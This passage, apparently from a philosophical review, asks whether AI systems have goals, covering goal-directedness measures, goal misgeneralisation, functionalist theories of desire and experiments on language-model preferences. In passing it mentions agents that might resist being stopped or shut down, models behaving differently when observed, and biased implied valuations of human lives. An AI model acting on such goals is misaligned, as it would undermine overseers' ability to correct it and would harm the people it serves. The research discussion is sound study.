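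Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar puzzle about arithmetic. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits both rules. If she is now asked for 68 plus 57, she will no doubt answer 125, but the sceptic can say that this is a mistake, because her own rule gives 5. Nobody can say which of her answers are mistakes without already knowing which rule she is following. Likewise, nobody can say that the man at the drinks machine chose badly without already knowing what he wants.

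Kripke's sceptic wants to know what makes an answer correct. Most people who attribute goals to AI would be satisfied with predicting what it will do next, which suggests a way to avoid the sceptic's problem.

### The goal that predicts best

On this reply, the right goal to attribute to a system is the one that best predicts its behaviour. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes two of his strategies of explanation. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. To take the intentional stance is to treat the object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett holds that people are entitled to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

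The intentional stance is a waste of effort for a falling stone. Newton's laws already predict the stone's path, and if we said that it wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The intentional stance has a clear advantage with AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of its policy network, which can play well without searching ahead, would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and gives an opponent a lot of useful information.

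The goal that Shah's recipe gives the twitching creature is flawed because it doesn't help us predict what the creature will do. To predict a twitch from the goal, we would first need to know the creature's whole policy, which is already enough to predict the twitch.

Predictions about new situations matter most. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, another post in Shah's series, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a table of moves. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second will lose to any sensible opponent. Only the first then seems to be trying to win. Someone could still say the second is trying to follow its table. The post doubts that this should count as a goal, but acknowledges having no theory of where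 to draw the line.

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. They call a system a "device" if one describes it by which inputs lead to which outputs, and an "agent" if one describes it by what it is trying to achieve. The observer starts with even odds and uses Bayes' rule to update them:

P(agent given behaviour) = G / (G + D).

G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the devices it might be. In the test, a triangle moved around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. Each possible agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was in front of them, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different devices, not counting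 random errors.

Langosco and colleagues used this method to define goal misgeneralisation. They generated artificial paths through a grid. Some went efficiently to the place where the target used to be, and others wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the first kind came from an agent, and about 7% for the second kind. It can therefore distinguish a system that competently pursues the wrong thing from one that wanders at random.

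However, the method can only find goals that somebody has included among the possibilities. With only four balloons, a direct path to the red one is strong evidence that it is the goal. If the possibilities included a utility function for every device, as in Shah's recipe, any device would count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues noticed that almost everything might look like an agent in one general version of their method. They suggested doubling the penalty for goals that take a long time to describe. This is sensible, but they suggested it because they already knew that not everything is an agent.

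### Scoring the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but they ask how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of whether it is an agent. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor can smell which end has cheese, and it moves either towards the cheese or away from it.

To score the mouse, one needs to know what behaviour the goal of getting cheese would predict. It would be too strict to predict that the mouse always gets the cheese, because a clumsy mouse may want cheese too. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. They then choose the level that best predicts the real mouse, and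 measure how much better it does than random guessing. For a single decision between n options, the score is

MEG = max over q of E[log q(action) − log(1/n)].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here q ranges over the policies just described, q(action) is the probability q gives to what the mouse does, and E is the average over the mouse's own behaviour. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms.

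Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the calculation is:

- average log probability under this policy: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- log probability under random guessing: log 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. These scores quantify Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that wanting is a matter of degree. However, the maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so a high score in a big maze isn't directly comparable to one in a corridor.

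A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, and the worst possible performance is as unlikely to be an accident as the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. This would stop the observer from saying that the mouse is pursuing cheese when it is avoiding it, but it assumes that a system that pursues something tends to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann said that this sort of assumption about planners was necessary.

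When the observer doesn't know what the system is after, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of utility functions for the one that scores highest as a predictor of the system's behaviour. In one of their experiments, the best predictor differed from the goal behind the behaviour. An agent had to cross a small grid to a target while avoiding a cliff, and they extended the target from one square to a strip several squares long. The agent followed the best policy for the whole target by going to the nearest part of it. As the target grew, the score for the whole target fell, because more policies would have reached it. The score for the best utility function they could find stayed high, because it picked out only the squares that the agent visited. This narrow goal better predicts where the agent goes from its usual starting point, but the broad one might be a better predictor if the starting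 point were moved.

The score also cannot separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. A tester can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in what the agent does in the short term, but a high score for the intermediate state doesn't show that the agent is ultimately after it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned rewards only by opening chests, for which it needed keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, and an observer would have said that it collected keys in order to open chests. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

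Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is much more likely to result from picking a reward function at random and solving for a nearly optimal policy than from picking a policy at random. In small artificial environments, the policies that rated highly tended to keep more states within reach and to get stuck in one place less often. Such a measure might serve as a warning that a system is pursuing something, but it doesn't identify what the system is pursuing.

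### How much cheese does the mouse want?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises both the MacDermott score and methods that look for goals in a network's internal activity. One of its objections is that behaviour does not settle how specific a goal is. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within the hour. For any goal one can describe, a slightly more specific one fits the behaviour equally well, and the paper finds no general way to choose between them.

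A defender can answer part of this objection with further tests, such as replacing the cheese with cream cheese or putting a second piece in the maze, and seeing where the mouse goes. No series of tests will be complete, but it needn't be, because many of the remaining differences don't affect any prediction anyone wants to make. People's goals are often just as indefinite. Someone who wants a cup of tea may have no view about whether it should be Assam or Darjeeling, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't want tea. The objection is more serious when a small difference in the description makes a large difference to behaviour. "Finish the report" and "finish the report unless someone tells me to stop" may fit an agent equally well for months, but its operators care very much which is right.

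The paper also describes cases in which the score seems to give the wrong answer. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse strolling about may behave identically, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both of them 0. The paper's objection is that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every mouse there counts as maximally directed at cheese. A black hole in the middle of a maze would have a similar effect, since it would swallow the mouse whichever way it ran. These cases show only that a choice gives no evidence about a goal when it can't affect whether the goal comes about. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. Testing both mice in a maze with cheese could provide the missing evidence.

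Goals are harder to identify when there are two mice. If mouse A turns away from the smell of cheese, mouse B has to decide whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what A expects B to do, which depends on what B expects of A. Measures designed for one agent leave out these mutual expectations, and the calculation needed to include them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical obstacle rather than a reason to think that the mice have no goals. But it affects the systems people most want to assess, because AI agents increasingly deal with people and other AI agents.

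*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It argues that a score measures how well a system fits the model the observer has chosen, and that different observers may reasonably choose different models. The paper recommends watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without trying to say what their goals are. It accepts that goal-directedness measures may still be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

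The mouse's score depends on the observer's choices, but it need not be a matter of opinion. Two observers who agree on the possible goals, the variables and the range of situations should get the same score. The speed of a train is relative in a similar way, since a passenger and a person on the platform will measure different speeds and both will be correct. However, physicists have a rule for converting one observer's speeds into another's, while nobody has a rule for converting the score a mouse gets under one list of goals into the score it would get under another.

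The defender might also experiment instead of passively observing. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues, on which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. The program that works out its moves at noughts and crosses meets this definition because it would play differently if the rules changed, while the program with the table would not. MacDermott and colleagues think that studying such changes might separate true goals from those that only happen to fit the usual conditions, but they leave the work to others. Even this test requires us to decide what counts as the system. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ran past it, but agents trained with some scattered coins learned to get them. The system adapted if it includes the training process,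 but not if it is only the finished network.

### What the predictive standard assumes

Before researchers moved the coin, "get the coin" and "go right" both predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the goal that predicts best could not decide between them, and a sensible person would probably have guessed wrong. "Go right" predicted better after the coin moved, but by then the observer had already seen what the agent would do. The rule is most useful when one simple goal has kept predicting a system's behaviour across many different conditions, which is why it is reasonable to say that Stockfish aims to win. It is least useful when a system first meets something unlike anything it has met before, such as an attempt to shut it down.

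In the meantime, the observer has to rely on judgements about which goals are likely. Langosco and colleagues expect trained agents to pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, or that bring more frequent signs of progress. "Go right" is easier to learn than "get the coin", and agents collect keys before they open chests. These generalisations about training are plausible, and would have led to better guesses about the agents' goals than their successes did.

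Someone who defines goals by examples still needs a theory of goals if he relies on the predictive standard. He could point to the mouse, the chess engine and AlphaGo, and say that other systems have goals when we can predict them in the same way. But to apply this to a new system, he has to decide which goals are possible, how competent the system might be, what range of behaviour to predict, and whether doing reliably badly at something counts as pursuing it. Together these decisions amount to a theory of goals, even if examples suggested it.

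The score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If a goal may concern the agent's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score, as Shah's recipe would suggest. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how strongly a language model is directed at the text it produces would not be very informative. They recommend leaving out actions and looking at effects on the world. But if the observer leaves out what the system is actually directed at, the score may be misleadingly low, and the behaviour may not reveal the omission. They suggest that researchers may one day be able to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned and use it to find out which things in the world the network is directed at.

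## Must a goal be something inside the system?

Someone who read the code of the two noughts-and-crosses programs in Shah's series could tell which one works from the rules and which from a table, without having to test them under changed rules. Many philosophers think that goals and desires are like the first program's rule about what counts as winning. On their view, a goal is a state inside a system that helps to produce the system's behaviour, and the behaviour is only evidence of the goal.

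If a goal is a state inside the system, an agent can have wants that never show in its behaviour, like a shy man who wants to sing in public but never does. And if "get the coin" and "go right" both fit everything an agent has done, there may still be a fact about which goal it has. But a neural network has a vast number of internal states that help produce its behaviour, and most of them are not goals, so the theory has to say what a state must do to count as one.

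### Lewis's murder story

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a method for this in "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972). He imagined a detective telling a household how X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand the story because the detective tells them what each one did and how they dealt with one another. When they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, they need no further argument to conclude that the detective meant them.

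Lewis thought that mental words work in the same way, with common sense in place of the detective. Everybody knows platitudes about what makes people want things and what they do as a result. Suppose there were only three:

1. Seeing a tap running usually causes state B.
2. Going without water usually causes state D.
3. B and D together usually cause a person to go to the tap and drink.

B is the belief that there is water at the tap and D is the desire for water. Each seems to need the other in its definition. Lewis avoids the circle by writing the three platitudes as one statement, T(B, D), and defining both states at once:

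(B, D) = the one pair of states (x, y) for which T(x, y) is true.

The definition now mentions only taps, water, drinking and causes. Scientists discover what the desire for water is by looking for the state that fits this definition, which in people will presumably be a brain state. The real list of platitudes is much longer and some of them may be false, so Lewis required only a near fit. If no state comes close to fitting, the words don't refer to anything.

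In a chess engine, the record of the current position plays roughly the same role as B, and the rule for what counts as a win plays roughly the same role as D. Together they lead to a move. But a person's desire for water begins after hours without it, ends after a drink, and may give way to the need to catch a train. Nothing starts or satisfies the engine's rule in this way, and no other goal competes with it. Whether the rule is close enough to a desire depends on which platitudes matter most.

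### The madman and the Martian

Lewis tested this kind of theory against two imaginary people in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). The madman's pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but his mind is hydraulic, and when someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid. Lewis thought both were possible, so a theory that identifies pain with a human brain state leaves out the Martian, and a theory that identifies it with whatever state plays the usual role leaves out the madman.

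Lewis's solution was that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the brain state that plays this role in people generally, while the Martian is in the state that plays it in Martians. For Lewis, a population counts as more appropriate if it is our own, if it includes the individual in question, if that individual is not exceptional in it, and if it is a natural kind such as a species.

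People who expect an AI to have desires usually imagine something like Lewis's Martian. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a computer can't want things because it is made of the wrong material. But Lewis stipulated that the Martian's state had the usual causes and effects, and we don't know whether an AI has any state that does.

An AI could also resemble the madman. Suppose a certain internal pattern normally keeps a model working on its assigned task. In one run, an engineer blocks the pattern's influence, and the model drifts off task although the pattern is still active. By Lewis's reasoning, the model might still have the goal of doing the task. Having a goal is different from merely representing someone else's desire. A model that reads *Moby-Dick* may represent Ahab's desire to kill the whale but, like a human reader, it need not want the whale dead.

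It is harder to say which population an AI belongs to. Developers often retrain a model slightly to produce a variant with nearly the same weights. If a pattern has unusual effects in the variant, we could call the variant a mad member of the old kind or a sane member of a new one, and the goals we attribute to it would depend on which we chose. Lewis's account also implies that a creature that is mad, alien and the only one of its kind can't have desires, since its state doesn't play the right role in any population. A new AI system could easily fit that description.

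### Representing the board and wanting to win

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein take existing theories of mental states and check whether language models meet their conditions. They contrast this with the method of Cappelen and Dever, who start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They look first for internal representations, and collect five conditions from different theories:

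- The state carries information about the world.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
- It takes part in reasoning of a familiar kind.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It acquired its role through some process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes applied to the model's internal activity could classify each square as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. This shows that the activity carries information about the board, but not that the model uses it. The activity might contain only a record of the moves, from which a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the position. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that researchers can test whether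 the model uses the information by editing the activity so that it stands for a different position and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. They conclude that language models meet all five conditions.

But Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves, and it could represent every square of the board without preferring one result to another. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a system with desires must also have stable dispositions to act. They find some evidence of these in coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. But the user specifies the agent's goal, the agent may remember nothing from one session to the next, and its training may have left it with a mix of competing tendencies.

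The first of these complications seems the least serious, since a soldier ordered to hold a bridge still has the goal of holding it. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat, because a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another agent was writing yesterday. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour.

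The first reply preserves goals but makes values harder to find, since an agent that lasts for one session has little time to show a lasting priority. The second could preserve both, but nearly any answer might please some user, so the second reply needs independent support. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They expect the question to be easier for people who identify desires with internal representations, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

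### Learning what serves a goal

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) considers how a system learned to act. He starts with criteria he takes from Fred Dretske, on which a system is an agent if it has learned to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin finds these criteria too generous because they include systems trained by supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct output for each example, as well as those trained by reinforcement learning. He counts only the second kind as agents, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning how well its effects serve a goal.

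Whether an image classifier labels a photograph "cat" or "dog" has no effect on which photograph comes next, whereas a move in chess changes the position the player will face. Teaching slides from Sorbonne Université explain Butlin's criterion as requiring a system to modify itself in response to information about goals, so that it becomes more likely to serve them over several steps.

By this standard, two chess engines could make the same moves and only one of them be an agent. AlphaZero counts as an agent because it learned by reinforcement from games against itself, but Deep Blue does not if its engineers did all the learning and wrote the results into the program. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, another of Butlin's papers, adds that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment have a form of agency that may reasonably be called acting for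 reasons. Requiring a system to have done its own learning is a sensible way to distinguish the engineers' achievement from the machine's. But it also implies that an exact copy of AlphaZero that came about by chance would not be an agent, which is harder to accept.

Butlin is also unsure whether language agents are agents at all, since they choose outputs by querying a language model (abstract of "The agency in language agents", PhilPeople). Predicting the next fragment of text is more like labelling photographs than playing chess. But developers now also train models by reinforcement, and rewarding success over many steps would make a model sensitive to instrumental value. When Claude Fable 5 repaired its chess engine between rounds, its weights stayed fixed but its notes and code changed. If the notes and code were part of the system, the system modified itself.

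### "Hat" or "cat"

Intentions involve more commitment than desires. A person may want both to go out and to stay at home, but can't sensibly intend to do both. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a study in which Williams looked for states like intentions inside language models. Williams used five conditions based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman: an intention has the function of making the world match its content, can concern a distant outcome, can be abstract enough to be satisfied in many ways, involves commitment, and plays a central part in planning.

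Williams examined two kinds of internal state. A function vector represents a task the model has learned from a few examples and causes the model to carry it out. An output feature directly affects which word the model is likely to produce. Both can be abstract and can concern words at least ten positions ahead. Their function is plausibly to direct what the model writes.

The evidence for commitment was weaker. When a model had apparently selected "hat" as the last word of a couplet, "cat" also influenced the words it wrote before the rhyme. Williams concluded that if such states are intentions, they are not quite like human ones. Friedman and Duede reply that people often plan with an alternative in mind. Someone who intends to catch the train may leave early enough to take the bus if the train is cancelled, but she still intends to take the train.

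### Eight marks of desire

Cappelen and Dever use a list of marks from the philosopher Tim Schroeder. According to Friedman and Duede, they hold that a system has desires if it meets enough of the following:

1. It tends to do what it believes will bring about the thing it desires.
2. It tends to be pleased when it seems to have the thing and displeased when it seems not to.
3. It tends to believe that the thing is good.
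4. It tends to attend to reasons for having the thing.
5. It tends to desire what is good.
6. It tends to desire what it needs to survive and reproduce.
7. It normally desires pleasure and is averse to pain.
8. Information that bears on whether it has the thing tends to capture its attention.

A chess engine has something like the first mark, if its record of the position counts as a belief. It arguably has the eighth too, since its search spends more time on promising moves. The assistant told to win at chess more plausibly has both, and it can also consider reasons for winning. It may say that winning is good, but this could be imitation. Nobody knows whether it can feel pleasure. The list sets no minimum number of marks and doesn't rank them by importance. A hedonic theorist would say that the other marks don't amount to a desire without the second.

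The table applies these accounts to the two chess players:

| What the account requires | Chess engine | Assistant told to win at chess |
|---|---|---|
| The common-sense causal role of a desire | Partly, as its one aim never competes with others | More fully, if some internal state plays the role |
| Representations and stable dispositions to act | Yes, within chess | Representations, yes; stability, open |
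| Learned sensitivity to what serves a goal | AlphaZero, yes; Deep Blue, no | Probably, if rewarded for success over many steps |
| The marks of an intention | Weak, as it can choose afresh each move | Some, but commitment is doubtful |
| Enough marks of desire | Probably not | Perhaps, if pleasure is not essential |

The engine's aim is more stable, but the assistant's aims are connected to reasons and to other aims in more of the ways that people's desires are. No account puts one above the other in every respect, and Butlin's account distinguishes between two engines that most people would describe in the same way.

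### Which system has the goal?

If a goal must be inside the system, we also need to know where the system begins and ends. The same network can take part in many conversations at once. In one it may be trying to win at chess, and in another to lose to a child without making it obvious. The goal of winning might belong to the network, to the character it plays in that conversation, or to the conversation itself.

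Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) describes the thing people talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing a desire for it. Chalmers leaves open whether the quasi-agent has any mental states, and allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map may have a quasi-desire to cover the whole flat. Quasi-desires are therefore close to wants in the thin sense.

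Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the four candidates Chalmers considers for what a user of a language model is talking to. The first is the model's weights, but these are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine uses them. The second is a particular machine, but one machine handles many conversations, and the company may move a conversation between machines. The third is a "virtual instance", a running copy of one model that different machines carry out in turn, but a company can change models halfway through a conversation and the speaker seems to survive. Chalmers prefers the fourth, a thread, which is a series of processing stages in which each stage receives the record of the conversation from the one before.

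The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion in a conversation is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, with only the text to connect them. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) answer that two running copies of the same model have the same dispositions, so a move between them need not break psychological continuity. They admit that this doesn't cover a switch to a different model. They also argue, more generally, that the character emerges from the exchange between the model and the user, so it was never inside the model.

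Keeling and Street compare this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Onlookers could predict some of the game from what the Queen wants, but attributing wants only to Roberta and Callum gives a simpler and more robust explanation, so the Queen has no mind of her own. With chatbots, they argue, we can't predict the conversation efficiently without attributing mental states to the character. If Dennett is right that mental states require only useful patterns of this kind, the character has mental states. Keeling and Street claim only that this is plausible, and do not try to prove Dennett's theory.

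The network may be more like Roberta than Keeling and Street allow. Congdon points out that prompting a chatbot to play a villain can immediately reverse its apparent desires, and telling it to act as a Python interpreter can make the character disappear. Keeling and Street could say that one character has replaced another, but a tendency to play whatever part the prompt suggests would explain both changes. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that the gap between playing a role and really having desires might narrow if agents had longer lives and lasting memories.

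Whether a goal is internal can depend on which system we say has it. An instruction to win at chess is outside the network's weights but inside the thread. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in his notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook was part of his memory. If so, a prompt or a file of notes might also be part of an assistant's mind.

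An AI's goals need not all belong to the same thing. Congdon mentions the support for animal welfare that Claude models seem to show in many contexts. This is more plausibly a priority of the network, or of the character it has been trained to usually play, whereas the goal of winning a particular game belongs more naturally to the thread. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw an AI's boundaries, including around an instance, a model or a persona. Someone who asks whether an AI wants to avoid being shut down should therefore say whether they mean the end of a conversation or the retirement of a model.

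### Feathers and flight

Friedman and Duede object that looking inside a model is too fragile a method for deciding what it believes, desires or intends. A state that meets a short list of conditions for belief may also fit the description of something else. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does in court, but a belief would also guide what she does elsewhere. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones won't reveal this difference unless someone varies the setting. The probe may not even be detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that one such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not".

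The objection extends to desire. Friedman and Duede argue that even perfect access to a model's internal states might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it wants, if we don't know how those states affect its behaviour in different environments. In a comparison borrowed from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather by itself, but someone who has watched birds flap their wings knows what to ask about feathers. They recommend observing models while varying their training, prompts, the tools they can use, and how much of the earlier conversation they can see. Researchers could do this without deciding whether models have mental states.

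This is good advice about where to begin, but behaviour in many settings can still fit more than one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies even to an observer who knows everything a system would ever do. Friedman and Duede also recognise a practical problem, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals. If changing one internal state redirects an agent from the coin to the wall in many levels, that is evidence about its goal that watching alone could not provide.

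Friedman and Duede do not reject such work, but they say it can't give a full account, or even most of one. A researcher needs to observe behaviour in many settings to know which internal states are worth changing and what the change has done. But a researcher can use behaviour in this way without accepting that a goal is only a pattern of behaviour.

### Which theory?

Even if researchers could trace every internal state of the assistant, they would still have to choose a theory of desire. A state that keeps the assistant working towards a win could count as a desire on Stalnaker's account but not on the hedonic one. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike existing minds that there is no fact about how our present concepts apply to them. The models might instead show that the theories are mistaken.

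Philosophers often judge these theories by how well they fit clear cases. Lewis wanted a theory that allowed for both the madman and the Martian because he was already convinced that both could be in pain. The platitudes in his definition also come from ordinary judgements about people. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, proposes that complex desires about the world must be built from simpler ones. Part of this theory's appeal is that it fits the intuition that AlphaGo doesn't "really care". Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, used AlphaGo to show that it can be helpful to say a program wants to win. People who disagree about whether AlphaGo is a clear case of wanting may therefore prefer different theories of desire, and they can't use those theories to settle the disagreement.

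## What do tests on language models show?

Anyone who tests a language model for goals or values has to treat some behaviour as a clear case of having them. Researchers have used consistent choices, extra effort, reports of motivation and success at reaching a target. In people these usually go together. A woman who always says she would rather save pandas than cockroaches will probably give more to a panda charity than to a cockroach charity. A language model can show one of these signs without the others, so we need to check which one each experiment measured.

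### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent choices in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle, and showed them to the models in pairs. Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

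They then looked for scores that would explain these probabilities. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering, and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and about 0.84 if they differ by the square root in the formula.

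No set of scores can fit a model's choices well if they are circular, like those of the man who paid a penny for each swap of fruit. A model that chose by coin toss would make circular choices in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible results are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60% of the time.

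Some of the preferences were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs" and that AIs are acquiring goals and values of their own.

There is strong evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, and consistency is one mark of a value. But a value also shapes what someone does, and a dog-show judge can rank spaniels consistently without caring which one wins. The museum question doesn't test this, because it requires only an answer about which painting the model would save. Probes could also predict the scores from the larger models' internal activity, which makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of the questions. But a network can represent a ranking, as Othello-GPT represented the board, without preferring one outcome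 to another.

### Sixty giant pandas

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first repeated the paired choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Some outcomes were political policies, and others were saving a certain number of animals or of people of a given religion or nationality. The models again chose consistently, and the fitted scores predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

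Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For example, a model might write about replacing street parking with bike lanes, with the lives of 60 giant pandas as the prize. A matching prompt offered an outcome from the bottom third of the model's ranking instead of the top third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the prizes. Majority vote produced a winner in 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs.

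Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided contests, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. To check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt. They tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length, rare words and depth of argument, and *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on LessWrong summarising the work, reports how many moved in the direction the judges favoured:

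| What one prompt had and the other lacked | Contests won | 95% interval | Features that moved the judges' way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plea for the greatest possible effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 66.1% |
| A high-ranked prize in place of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 52.5% |
| A harmful prize in place of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 40.7% |

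A larger gap between the two prizes did not detectably raise the win rate, although it should have if the problem was that the preferred prizes were not attractive enough. The slope was 0.0040 (95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). When Zhou and Ackerman compared prompts that offered a prize with prompts that offered none, the slope against the prize's utility was 0.0047 (−0.0060 to 0.0154). Both intervals include zero. The models wrote no better even when they were offered the chance to save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing made no difference either. They had room to improve, since the plea for effort improved their work.

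A small effect remains possible. Zhou and Ackerman also estimate, after adjusting for differences between models, tasks and kinds of outcome, that the win rate rises by 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The gaps between prizes ran from 0.31 to 4.23 units. At the top of that interval, the win rate would be about 12.5 points higher for the largest gap than for the smallest, which is less than half as much as the plea for effort raised it above 50%.

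Zhou and Ackerman also tried tasks with objectively correct answers. On one set of programming problems, the models solved 57.74% when offered a high-ranked prize, 59.46% when offered a low-ranked one and 57.32% when offered none. These results add little, because according to the post even a strong plea for effort did not improve scores on that test. If the models were already doing their best, the test could not show what would make them try harder.

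Models' preferences may still affect their other outputs. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but their preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. For example, a model might recommend the panda charity to a user but not write a better essay when the essay would benefit that charity.

### Worse work for a bad cause

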